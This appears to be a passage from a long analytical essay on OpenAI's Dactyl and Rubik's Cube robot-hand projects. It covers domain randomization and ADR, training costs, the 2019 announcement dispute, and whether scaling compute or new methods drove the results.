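The first increase thus used 45% more compute to reach the same skill, and the second used 11% more. The Dota team got a worse return from making its batch eight times larger, which sped up early training by a factor of only 2.5.

All of this happened in the simulator, and the team did not report whether policies trained on more hardware turned the real block any better. The test also measured how quickly a policy reached a given skill level, not how skilled it could eventually become. If the 5.5-fold ratio held for the whole run, one GPU and 768 cores would have produced the same policy in about eleven and a half days instead of 50 hours. The speedup matters to a team that wants to try many versions, but it doesn't show that the task was impossible on smaller machines. Alex Ray, one of the engineers, told MIT Technology Review that more processing power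 and more randomization would improve Dactyl, and that he didn't think the team had hit the limit.

Much of OpenAI's hardware ran a slow simulator. In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) moved the physics onto the GPU, where thousands of simulated hands could practise at once. With one GPU, a policy without memory reached 20 successes in a row in under an hour; they say this took 30 hours on OpenAI's cluster. A policy with an LSTM reached 37 in just under six hours, compared with about 17 hours for OpenAI. They used the same observations as OpenAI and similar randomization, but left out the delays and the slack in the tendons, which made the task easier. They did not try these policies on a real Shadow hand.

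### What the methods did

The team also trained policies that each left out one component and tested them on the robot. The table shows the number of successes in a row with motion capture.

| Missing from training | Median | Best of ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 50 |
| Noise in the observations | 8.5 | 45 |
| Randomized physics | 2 | 7 |
| Added faults, such as delays and slack | 2 | 16 |
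| All randomization | 0 | 6 |
| Memory in the policy | 3.5 | 15 |
| Memory in the policy and the value network | 3 | 15 |

The randomization results are the most reliable because the team alternated between these five policies on the same robot, so wear and repairs affected them all alike. The policy trained without any randomization reached no targets in six of its ten trials. Leaving out the noise made no clear difference, probably because motion capture is so precise. With cameras, which are less precise, leaving it out lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

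The evidence on memory is weaker. The team tested those policies at different times, and by the rank test, equally good policies would differ this much by chance about 4% of the time. The result does fit the simulations, where the LSTM achieved about twice as many rotations as a policy without memory. Without randomization, when the hand was always the same, the two kinds of policy learned equally fast and ended up equally good. This suggests that memory helped by letting the policy adapt to the hand it was controlling.

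Andrychowicz and colleagues seem to have trained only one policy of each kind, so luck in training also affects the whole table. They saw almost no variation between training runs in the simulator, but Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) later found in *DeXtreme* that policies from different runs could behave very differently on a real robot, even with identical randomization. This variation could account for some of the difference that memory made, but it is unlikely to explain why all three policies without the main kinds of randomization did so badly.

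Handa and colleagues, most of them at the chip company Nvidia, also provide the best check on whether the approach works for other researchers. They trained a policy with PPO, an LSTM and hand-chosen randomization for a cheaper, four-fingered hand, and used only cameras to track the block. The policy's median number of successful rotations in a row was 14.5, 9.5 and 9.5 on three different days, similar to Dactyl's 11.5 with cameras. The same kind of policy averaged about 35 in simulation, so there was still a reality gap.

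Handa and colleagues estimated that, at cloud prices from October 2022, Dactyl's training run would cost $14,280, about 26 times the $554 for their own. They had newer GPUs, but the larger change was that they didn't need the 384 servers Dactyl had used to run its simulator.

Dactyl's approach is still common. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that 49 used PPO, and that researchers still judge how well a hand turns objects by OpenAI's tolerance of 0.4 radians or a stricter one. Abuelsamen considers domain randomization the least disciplined part of this work. In two projects, the published code didn't match the paper in what it randomized or by how much. Since 2024, more of the surveyed methods have learned from human demonstrations than from practice in a simulator.

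### Why Dactyl supports one claim better than the other

Dactyl is good evidence for claim (a), that existing algorithms go further with more compute than researchers thought. The team used PPO, then a year old, without having to change it. The result surprised Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, who said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* that she was "kind of amazed" and would not have imagined that OpenAI could make it work. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley who was not part of the project, called the approach "a plausible path forward" for tasks where physical experiments are very hard.

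However, the evidence covers only certain kinds of task. Handa and colleagues point out that turning a block can be simulated, has an obvious reward and is easy to evaluate, while cooking a meal, for example, is much harder to evaluate. Rodney Brooks, who founded a company that made industrial robots, did not expect Dactyl to be useful in industry any time soon.

Dactyl gives much less support to claim (b), that scale has driven progress more than new ideas. Compute and randomization each achieved little here without the other, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the result each one produced. A policy without randomization could master the simulated block in an hour and a half, but the one the team tried on the robot had a median of 0. More practice in the same inaccurate simulator would probably not have helped, though the team didn't report testing this. With randomization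 but only three years of practice, the policy would still have been far from fully trained.

Several of the ideas were also recent. PPO, the better-informed value network and some of the main work on randomizing physics all dated from 2017, so Dactyl might not have been possible two years earlier even with the same computers. (The LSTM, from 1997, is a better example of an old method that benefited from more compute.)

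The team's own history suggests that learning in the simulator was the easier part. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it had solved the cube in simulation by July 2017, but a year later could only turn a block on the real hand. According to Nakashima (2018), in *A robotic hand can juggle a cube—with lots of training*, OpenAI paid Google $3,500 for the computers that trained Dactyl, while a team of researchers worked on the hand for about a year. The $3,500 presumably leaves out earlier and failed runs, but the researchers' time must have cost far more than the final run. Their work included calibration, choosing sensors and deciding what to randomize. Fast training probably helped with this work too, in line with Sutskever's 2017 argument for running big experiments quickly.

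## The Rubik's Cube hand of 2019 and what followed

In October 2019, OpenAI announced that its robot hand could solve a Rubik's Cube. The team had been working towards this since May 2017, and its earlier work with the block was an intermediate step. The new system kept the Shadow hand, PPO and the Rapid training system, and was again trained only in a simulator. The main addition was automatic domain randomization (ADR), a method for deciding how widely to vary the simulator.

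### The task

A standard program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out how to solve the puzzle, and the neural networks had to carry out its moves with the hand. OpenAI found that turning the top face was far easier than turning any other, so the hand only had to turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top. This is still difficult, because a face slightly out of line can lock the others. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told MIT Technology Review that it was "actually much harder" than rotating a block.

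The policy also needed the angle of each face as input. A center sticker looks the same after a quarter turn, so a single image of an ordinary cube doesn't show how far the face has turned. For most experiments, the team used a commercial "smart" cube that it had rebuilt with better sensors. This cube reported the angles by Bluetooth, with an average error of about 6 degrees. For the other experiments, the team cut a corner off each center sticker of an ordinary cube and trained a vision network to read the angles. In both cases, cameras tracked the cube's position and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

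### How automatic domain randomization works

In 2018 the team had set each range of variation by hand and spent months adjusting the ranges after tests on the robot. A policy trained on ranges that are too narrow fails on the real hand, but if they are too wide it may never learn the task. ADR adjusts each range according to how well the policy copes at its edges:

1. Training starts with a single value for every parameter, such as friction or the size of the cube, so all the ranges have zero width.
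2. In about half of the simulated attempts, the program picks one parameter and sets it to the lowest or highest value in its range. It draws the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
3. After 240 attempts at that edge, the program averages the number of successes per attempt.
4. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the edge outward by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the edge inward by the same step.
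5. In the remaining attempts, it draws every parameter at random. The policy trains on both kinds of attempt.

One step changes the size of the cube by about 0.3%. The simulated cube was 5.7 cm wide at the start, and by the end of training its width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, about 50 steps in each direction. Gravity ended up ranging from 6 to 14 m/s².

OpenAI measured the total amount of variation by averaging the logarithms of the widths of all d ranges:

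H = (1/d) × Σ log(highest value − lowest value)

If every range becomes 10% wider, H rises by about 0.1. Handa and colleagues later used the same measure but call it a rough proxy, because widening one parameter's range may make the task much harder than widening another's.

ADR can only vary what the simulator includes. To imitate errors nobody had thought of, the team let a small neural network with random weights interfere with the hand's movements and push the cube, and drew new weights for each attempt. This worked better than training a network to be a good opponent, probably because random networks interfere in more varied ways.

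The largest runs used 64 GPUs and 29,440 processor cores, nearly five times as many cores as Dactyl used. Over several months, the team trained the network on about 13,000 years of simulated practice. That was 130 times as much as for the block and more than a quarter of what OpenAI Five had when it beat OG. Like the Dota team, the robotics team kept changing its network without restarting training. It trained each new network to imitate the old one instead of using the Dota team's surgery, so it could change the layers freely.

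### Success rates

OpenAI tested each policy in ten trials on the robot. To save labor, it started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, always with the same sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Solving the cube by reversing the sequence would be about equally hard, so OpenAI counted completing all 43 steps as a solve. It also filmed the hand solving a cube that was already scrambled.

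| Training | Source of face angles | Median steps | At least 22 steps | All 43 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months (XL) | Sensors in the cube | 12.5 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months (XXL) | Sensors in the cube | 22 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months (XXL) | Cameras | 10.5 | 20% | 0% |

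The best policy's success rates of 60% and 20% became the headline figures. They came from only ten trials, so the true rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 26% to 88% and from 3% to 56%, respectively.

OpenAI's announcement described the 20% as the success rate for a "maximally difficult" scramble that requires 26 turns. But the test used a random sequence that happened to contain 26 turns. Only about three positions of the cube require that many, so the test scramble almost certainly had a shorter solution. The 20% measures how often the hand got through a very long sequence without failing.

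Long sequences are unforgiving. In its ten trials the best policy completed 268 steps and failed 8 times, since two trials reached the limit of 50 steps. That is a failure rate of 8/276, or 2.9% per step. If every step were equally risky, the chances of completing 22 and 43 steps would be

0.971^22 ≈ 52% and 0.971^43 ≈ 28%

which is close to what OpenAI observed. To complete all 43 steps nine times out of ten, the hand could fail on only about 0.25% of steps, a rate twelve times lower.

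### Evidence that the policy adapts

OpenAI believed ADR worked because it forced the policy to adapt. If the ranges are wide enough, no single way of handling the cube works in every simulated environment, so the policy has to use its memory to infer the properties of the hand and cube. This meta-learning is narrow, because the network's weights stay fixed after training and the policy learns only about the physics of its surroundings.

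To test this, the team ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. After the 10th and 30th flips, the team either erased the policy's memory, changed the physics or disabled a joint. Flips slowed after a memory erasure or physics change, then sped up again. After a joint was disabled, failures rose sharply and then became rarer, but the policy never fully recovered.

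The team averaged the times only over trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise the hardest simulated hands would have dropped out of the average early, and even a policy that couldn't adapt would have seemed to improve. The policy was slow at first partly because each trial began with the cube in a random position. This probably explains why erasing its memory later, when the cube was already well placed, slowed it less.

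The team also repeated its 2018 test of what the LSTM stored about the object. The test again distinguished large cubes from small ones about 80% of the time, but its accuracy for mass was only 50–60%, hardly better than guessing. For policies trained on the block, accuracy for size rose from 68% to 83% as ADR widened the randomization ranges.

These experiments are good evidence of adaptation in the simulator, but the evidence from the real robot is anecdotal. The team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several turns and flips each time, but the team did not measure how much worse it performed.

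### The dispute over the announcement

OpenAI titled both its paper and its announcement "Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, called the announcement misleading and posted a detailed list of objections on Twitter. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, he mainly complained that the system had not figured out the solution itself, and he also objected to the 20% success rate. *Cube Controversy* reports that critics also pointed to the sensors in the cube. Marcus thought the work was impressive but suggested a title about manipulating the cube instead of solving it.

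OpenAI's announcement had already addressed the complaint about the solver. It named Kociemba's algorithm, and a footnote explained that the team had focused on perception and dexterity because these were still difficult for machines. Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* also noted that both the paper and the announcement disclosed the solver. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* rightly argued that a capable hand was a much greater achievement than a program that solves the puzzle. Even so, a reader who saw only OpenAI's title could easily have thought that the network had learned to solve the puzzle.

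The sensors are a more serious problem. OpenAI listed the sensor cube among its prototypes but did not mention that the 60% and 20% rates came from it. The paper did report results with cameras alone, and the hand never completed the full sequence in those ten trials. Much of the difference comes from vision, since the same policy controlled the hand in both tests.

The low success rate matters more for judging whether the hand was reliable enough to use than whether training in a simulator can produce this kind of skill. A policy that fails on 3% of steps has clearly learned to turn and flip a real cube.

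### A new idea or a way to spend compute?

The best evidence on this question comes from the block-rotation task, where the training method made a large difference with equal compute. OpenAI trained one policy with automatic domain randomization (ADR) and another with the hand-set randomization ranges of 2018, each for two weeks with the same hardware and settings. On the robot, the ADR policy managed a median of 11.5 rotations in a row, and the other managed 1. ADR's ranges were at least 60% wider on average.

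The comparison somewhat overstates ADR's advantage, because the team had changed the robot and the simulator since 2018 without adjusting the old ranges to match. When it reran the original 2018 policy, the median fell from 13 to 2. Careful adjustment by hand would probably have closed part of the gap, but ADR was meant to save that kind of work.

Widening the ranges gradually also saved compute. In simulation, policies trained on wide ranges from the start learned more slowly than the ADR policy, and the wider the ranges, the longer they took.

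Two weeks of training with ADR were not enough for the hand to complete the full sequence on the Rubik's Cube. The median was 3 steps with ADR and 2 without, and equally good policies would differ this much about one time in four. The hand completed the full sequence only after training for months on four times the hardware. During those months the team also improved the simulator, the network and ADR itself, so the success can't be attributed to compute alone. In a test on a simplified cube with only two moving faces, a more accurate model of the hand's joints and tendons raised the median from 5 rotations to 15.5.

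Handa and colleagues found that ADR also helped on their cheaper hand. On three different days, their best policy, trained with ADR, averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 block rotations in a row. A policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. A few very long runs raised the averages, and the medians improved less clearly, from 14.5, 9.5 and 9.5 to 14, 20.5 and 12. The ADR policy also trained for nearly twice as long. The researchers point out a weakness in the algorithm too. It widens one range at a time, so the result can depend on the order.

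Automatic domain randomization (ADR) is a new method, though it builds on earlier work on giving a learner gradually harder tasks. A policy trained on fixed ranges of simulation settings eventually masters them and has little left to learn. ADR is meant to make additional compute useful by continuing to make the task harder. The result supports the claim that existing algorithms go further with more compute, since the policy was still trained with PPO, but getting that benefit on a real robot required a new training method.

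### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI disbanded its robotics team not long after the result. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led the team, revealed this in a 2021 Weights & Biases podcast, *What could make AI conscious?*. *Bye Bye Bots* dates the closure to October 2020. Three years and three months earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years.

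Zaremba's main reason for disbanding the robotics team was a lack of data, which he said was "holding us back in terms of robotics". VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reported him saying that OpenAI could make "gigantic progress" wherever it had data, and that many other fields had plenty of it. He still believed in the team's approach, but thought it lacked some components needed for AGI. According to Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, the team had started out thinking it could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did OpenAI Disband Its Robotics Team?* reports that Zaremba had come to see pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, as more effective.

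Data was still a limitation after 13,000 years of practice, because all of it was with one hand and one object, in a simulator that the team had to build and correct themselves. More of the same practice would not have taught the hand to tie a shoelace. A language model, by contrast, can learn about thousands of subjects from text that people have already written.

The decision may also have been commercial. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) mentions commercial reasons for preferring language and media generation. It also describes a disagreement among roboticists over whether simulation would be enough for complex tasks, such as assembling electronics, or whether robots needed real-world data.

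### Cheaper training

Other researchers soon needed far less hardware, at least for the block. In 2021, *Isaac Gym* cut training from a cluster to a single GPU, though only in simulation. Much of this reduction came from the simulator. *Isaac Gym* reports that, with the same GPU and learning algorithm, raising the number of simulated hands from 256 to 16,384 cut training time from about 14 hours to about one. This version of the task had no randomization, so the policy was not ready for a real robot.

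Handa and colleagues' project, which did use a real hand, makes it possible to roughly separate the effects of cheaper simulation and more efficient learning. They estimate that 32 hours of training with manually set ranges amounted to 42 years of practice. At that rate, the 34 hours they priced come to about 45 years.

| | Dactyl, 2018 | Handa and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training, at 2022 prices | $14,280 | $554 |
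| Simulated practice | 100 years | About 45 years |
| Cost per simulated year | $143 | About $12 |

Simulating a year of experience took about one-twelfth the resources, and the policy needed less than half as many simulated years. Together these account for the 26-fold saving, most of which came from faster simulators and newer GPUs. Even the drop in simulated years may not reflect better learning methods, because the hand was simpler, with four fingers instead of five and a fixed wrist.

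The same team trained with ADR for 60 hours on 8 GPUs, at a cost of about $977. The team estimated the cost of OpenAI's two-week ADR run for the block at $215,685, but this is about four times too high because it assumes OpenAI's full hardware, and that run used only a quarter of it. The corrected figure is about $54,000, still 55 times the team's own cost.

Handa and colleagues' cheaper policy did about as well as OpenAI's two-week run, despite using only cameras. It did not match OpenAI's largest ADR policy, which had a median of 42 rotations with motion capture. Handa and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to the motion-capture markers or to the more varied simulations used to train OpenAI's policy. They did not attempt the Rubik's Cube.

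### Dexterous hands in 2025 and 2026

Since 2019, researchers have mostly tried to handle more kinds of objects. In *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation* (2021), Chen, Xu and Agrawal trained policies that could turn more than 2,000 different shapes in simulation, with the hand facing up or down. *Visual Dexterity* (2022) describes a real hand that could turn unfamiliar objects using one ordinary depth camera, typically in about seven seconds. It had trouble with awkward shapes such as a toy duck, which it dropped in 56% of trials. In 75% of the remaining trials, it turned the duck to within 0.4 radians of the target, so it succeeded in about a third of all trials.

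Some recent gains come from changes in method. *From Simple to Complex Skills* (2025) uses one policy to combine and direct low-level skills the hand has already learned, a form of the hierarchical RL that many researchers had expected long games to require. Training this way was more efficient than starting from scratch, but errors in estimating the object's position still build up over time, and the system fails if the object slips against a finger. *DexReMoE* (2025) blends several policies, each specialized in certain shapes, and still calls turning complex objects in the hand "an outstanding challenge".

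Abuelsamen found a shift towards human demonstrations, which are one way to get the data that Zaremba said was missing. In September 2026, nearly seven years after OpenAI's announcement, *FINGR* (2026) returned to the problem of solving a Rubik's Cube with a real robot hand.

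## How the results were read, and whether compute alone explains them

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, mainly because it lacked data. By then, many researchers had already drawn a more hopeful conclusion about scale, mostly from the Dota 2 results.

### Readings from 2018 and 2019

On June 25, 2018, when OpenAI Five could beat good amateurs, OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning could produce long-term planning "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations upon starting the project". A member of the team went further on the programmer forum Hacker News, writing that the result closely mirrored the story of deep learning, in which existing algorithms solved otherwise unsolvable problems once people ran them at large scale. The researcher added that the problem must have a simulator and that the approach still had to prove itself in the real world.

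Brockman gave Quartz a similar account the same day. "We just kept waiting for the magic to run out," he said of the returns to more compute (Gershgorn, 2018, *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*). He repeated the point in 2026, when he testified that the team had kept expecting the gains to peter out.

Outsiders were struck by how little was new. In notes posted on Reddit that month, the pseudonymous writer gwern called the method "incredibly simple" and pointed out that OpenAI had used no tree search (trying out possible lines of play before each move), no learned model of the game, no hierarchical RL, no imitation of people and no special algorithm for teams. Gwern estimated that training one agent cost about $1.1 million, based on a Google employee's estimate of cloud prices. Another commenter replied that spending a million dollars on a training run looks very different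 once there are a few examples of it working.

Two days after the announcement, Irpan wrote that the long horizon had surprised him most, because he had expected it to need something besides PPO. He had previously attributed AI capabilities about equally to hardware and software, and now leaned towards 60–40 for hardware. That is a modest change for someone who found the result exciting, and it rested partly on OpenAI's Retro Contest, in which tuned versions of PPO and Rainbow had beaten the other entries. Tuning an algorithm is different from giving it more compute, so the contest supports a higher opinion of old algorithms more than it supports the hardware hypothesis.

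Irpan also gave a reason for researchers to choose scale even if ideas mattered just as much. He joked that everyone in RL eventually decides the field must solve hierarchical RL and exploration, both of which are really hard. Researchers can take on a risky project that will probably stay stuck on small problems, or they can add GPUs, which never hurts and likely helps.

People who were impressed by the results drew different conclusions. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (July 2018) pointed out that AlphaGo could explore many lines of play in great depth, whereas OpenAI Five's network had to contain everything it needed to carry out a long plan. That makes OpenAI Five's result more impressive. But the post also said that the likely bottleneck for planning was people's ability to improve training methods.

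The *'OA5' directory*, an index of links about OpenAI Five on gwern's website, includes the bluntest statement of the scaling view, "If you want to solve a hard problem in reinforcement learning, you just scale", but doesn't name the speaker. It is probably Sutskever, because the entry directly before it is a talk he gave to Nvidia's engineers in 2018. Martin's report on that talk for Nvidia, *Reinforcement Learning 'Really Works' for AI Against Pro Gamers, OpenAI Trailblazer Says*, doesn't contain the remark, but it has Sutskever crediting OpenAI Five to "large scale RL", which fits. People who quote the remark should include its last clause, "provided you have a lot of experience". Experience here means practice data, and the robotics team could not get enough of it outside a simulator.

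### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019, a month before OpenAI Five beat OG, the RL pioneer Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that became the best-known statement of a related view. Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. In his account, building researchers' own knowledge of a task into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a much larger scale. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He did not mention Dota 2 or the robot hand, so the essay independently supports the general pattern but is not evidence about OpenAI's projects.

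OpenAI Five only partly fits Sutton's essay. It learned most of its play through practice, but it also depended on rewards and item scripts that people wrote from their knowledge of the game, an approach Sutton warned against. Berner and colleagues expected that the agent would eventually play better if it took over the scripted decisions, as Sutton would have.

The projects also did not get their compute the way Sutton described. He reasoned that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a researcher who waits a little longer than one project lasts will have far more of it. At Nvidia, Sutskever said that the compute used in leading systems had grown 300,000-fold in about five years. Hernandez and Brown calculate that Moore's law, in its original form, would have given a factor of 11 over seven years. Most of the growth therefore came from spending more money and running more chips at once, and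 it could continue only while somebody was willing to pay.

### The argument in steps

Nobody quoted above set out the reasoning in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI trained its agents with an algorithm that already existed.
2. It used far more compute than earlier RL projects had.
3. The agents did things that most researchers thought would need new methods.
4. Nothing else about the projects was new enough to explain this.
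5. So compute made the difference.
6. General methods with more compute have also won in chess, Go, speech and vision.
7. So scale is the main driver of AI progress, and more of it will take known methods the rest of the way.

Step 5 is a strong version of claim (a), that more compute improves existing algorithms further than researchers thought. Step 7 combines claim (b), about the history of the field, with claim (c), about what general AI will require.

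Step 1 is true, with a qualification. Berner and colleagues mention in a footnote that they considered other algorithms early on, including Q-learning and evolutionary strategies, and that PPO was the first to show progress. Q-learning estimates how good each action is, and can learn from old experience that PPO would have to throw away. They don't report how far the other methods got or whether more compute would have made them work. In a later post, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a researcher who works on such methods asks whether they have had any real-world success on the scale of AlphaGo or large language models, and points out that PPO and its relatives dominate RL for language models. If only some algorithms improve with scale, finding one that does is part of the explanation for the results.

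Step 3 depends on whether the agents planned ahead. Some readers in 2018 suspected that OpenAI Five was winning through fast, precise fighting. If so, the researchers who thought planning needed new ideas could still have been right. OpenAI's observations count against a purely mechanical explanation. The commentator Blitz judged the June 2018 version to be about as good as the median player at last-hitting, a basic mechanical task, yet it had taken games off a semi-professional team, so its strength must have come from something else. It also repeatedly gave up its own safer lane to control the enemy's, a strategy Blitz said he had learned only after eight years of play. These are impressions from a few games, and they don't separate planning from good teamwork in fights.

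Step 4 is the weakest, and most of the argument for compute alone depends on it.

### The four systems side by side

| | One-on-one bot, 2017 | OpenAI Five, 2018–19 | Dactyl, 2018 | Rubik's Cube hand, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO with self-play | PPO with self-play | PPO | PPO |
| Compute | Over 1,000 processor cores per experiment by June 2017 | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days | 6,144 cores and 8 GPUs for 50 hours | 29,440 cores and 64 GPUs for months |
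| New methods | Surgery | Team spirit; automated surgery | Recent randomization methods extended to a complex hand | Automatic domain randomization (ADR) |
| Hand-built parts | Item sets, shaped rewards, separately trained opening | Shaped rewards, scripts for items and courier, program for picking heroes | Calibrated simulator, ranges of variation, choice of sensors | Modified hand and cube, improved simulator, standard puzzle solver |
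| Measured return to compute | About 1.6 rating points per doubling, in later small experiments | 8 times the batch: 2.5 times faster early training | 8 times the hardware: 5.5 times faster, in simulation | Longer training with ADR: better transfer to the robot |
| Failures | Unfamiliar items and tricks | Both matches at The International 2018; attempt at 25 heroes | Sphere; frequent breakages | Full sequence completed in 2 of 10 trials, and in none with cameras alone |

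PPO is the only thing that stays the same across the table. Nearly everything else changed as compute rose, especially between the results that impressed people most, such as OpenAI Five's matches of August 2018 and April 2019.

The controlled tests of batch size and hardware show only that more compute saves time. They leave open how well the same methods would have performed with a tenth of the compute and unlimited time, or how well an older algorithm would have performed with the full amount of compute.

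The robotics team's tests with the block came closest to separating the effect of compute from that of method. OpenAI took three snapshots from a single training run with ADR and tried each on the real hand ten times. After 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days of training, the median numbers of rotations in a row were 0.5, 2 and 11.5. More training clearly helped with ADR, but a policy trained for just as long with manually set ranges had a median of only 1. In the simulator, that policy had done about as well as the final ADR policy, with both reaching a median of 50, the maximum. The benefit of two weeks of compute on the real hand therefore depended heavily on the training method.

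The vision network for the cube is an even clearer example. A network trained on randomized images misjudged the cube's orientation by 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images. A second network, trained without randomization, was off by only 4.0 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on real images. Two orientations picked at random differ by about 126 degrees on average, so the second network did no better on real images than guessing. Extra training on the same simulated images could hardly have helped, since the second network was already more accurate in simulation than the first.

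### Why exploration matters

More generally, compute alone can fall short in RL because an agent learns from rewards only after it has stumbled on some. Suppose the only reward comes after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in 2^20 attempts, roughly one in a million. With 40 choices, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Ten times as much compute allows ten times as many attempts, which is enough for only about three more choices, because log₂(10) ≈ 3.3.

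Sutskever seems to have made this point at the time. A commenter in gwern's thread reported that the Hacker News user ilyasut had corrected a claim about why learning was feasible. As the commenter understood it, the noise in PPO's updates grows exponentially with the difficulty of exploration, and the team had controlled it with self-play and shaped rewards.

Self-play helps because one of two equally bad players usually wins, so even a beginner gets a useful signal from most games instead of losing every time to a professional. This may be why the versions that OpenAI rewarded only for winning still learned to play well. Another commenter had suspected that the five-player game would be intractable without shaped rewards. gwern disagreed, citing the one-on-one experiment, and was mostly right. Berner and colleagues later described a small five-player version that learned without shaped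 rewards, though much more slowly.

Neither self-play nor reward shaping was new in 2017, so claim (a) still holds, provided there is a reasonable way of exploring. OpenAI stated that condition from the start, and without it "you just scale" would be bad advice.

### How much depends on the details of PPO

Calling PPO an existing algorithm also overlooks a good deal of implementation work. A program that runs a published algorithm includes many choices that the algorithm's description leaves out. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine such choices in OpenAI's standard PPO code. For example, the code rescales rewards and observations, sets the network's starting weights in a particular way, and shrinks the updates as training goes on.

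They tested whether these additions or the algorithm itself made PPO better than its predecessor, TRPO (trust region policy optimization). TRPO explicitly constrains how much each update may change the policy, while PPO uses clipping. The table gives average rewards on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, and they trained at least 80 agents for each entry.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
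|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On all three tasks, PPO and TRPO each did better with the additions than the other did without them. TRPO, the older algorithm, had the best result on Humanoid when it used the additions. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the additions account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

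Removing the clipping reduced the reward by only 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper, and made no clear difference on Humanoid. In the original PPO experiments, by contrast, the version without clipping did worse than a random policy on average. But Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each version, and the best they found without clipping had policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times smaller. Smaller steps probably have some of the same effect as clipping, since they also stop the policy from changing too much at once.

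Marcin Andrychowicz, the first-listed author of the Dactyl paper, later took part in a much larger study at Google, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020). The researchers put more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. When they picked all the choices at random, the agents learned little or nothing. The agent's behavior before any training, which papers rarely mention, was one of the most important choices. Making the weights in the policy's last layer much smaller at the start improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. Some choices had opposite effects on different tasks. Rescaling the value estimates was crucial on two of the five tasks but significantly hurt performance on another.

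The Google study, however, gave more support to PPO's central idea, because PPO's objective did best on four of the five tasks and close to best on the fifth. The two studies can be reconciled. Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with TRPO, which also limits how far the policy moves, while the Google team included methods with no such limit, and those did worse on every task. Keeping updates small seems to be what matters, and there are several ways to do it.

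These findings may apply only partly to Dota 2. The agents in the Google study trained for one or two million steps, fewer than OpenAI Five used in a single update at its peak. The study also scored agents in a way that favored fast learners, so a choice that only speeds up the first million steps would look important there but might hardly matter over ten months of training. The Dactyl team reported that PPO needed little tuning at scale. OpenAI Five also beat good amateurs while its code contained serious bugs, including one that heavily penalized a hero for reaching level 25. PPO learned despite these mistakes, so it can't be as delicate as the small studies suggest.

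But OpenAI also found that the agent learned faster once the team had fixed the bugs. Nobody trained full-scale Dota 2 agents while changing the details of PPO one at a time, and Berner and colleagues say that they set many details, "even some large ones", for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. The small studies therefore show that "the same algorithm with more compute" is a less precise description than it sounds, but not that compute mattered less than people thought.

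### Does engineering count as a new idea?

A defender of the scaling view can accept all this and reply that it is irrelevant. OpenAI built Rapid so that it could use more machines, and used surgery so that it wouldn't have to repeat earlier training. The script for buying items handled a part of the game that nobody considered a research obstacle. None of this taught the agents to plan. When researchers said in 2017 that the field needed new ideas, they meant methods like the ones on gwern's list, and OpenAI Five used none of them. At Nvidia, Sutskever made a similar point about the robot hand, presenting domain randomization as an old concept that simply worked very well.

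This is a good reply for Dota 2. Rerun was trained without surgery and became a stronger player than OpenAI Five, so surgery doesn't explain how the agents got so good, though it does explain how OpenAI met its deadlines.

The reply is less convincing for the robot hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed Dactyl's success on the real robot to randomization and calibration, the policy's memory, and large-scale training. A year later, in its summary of the Rubik's Cube work, OpenAI named two key components, "a novel algorithm" (ADR) and a robot platform built for machine learning, and didn't mention compute. Researchers have an incentive to stress what is new in a paper, just as Brockman had an incentive to stress scale when OpenAI was seeking money to scale further. But the block tests support the paper's emphasis.

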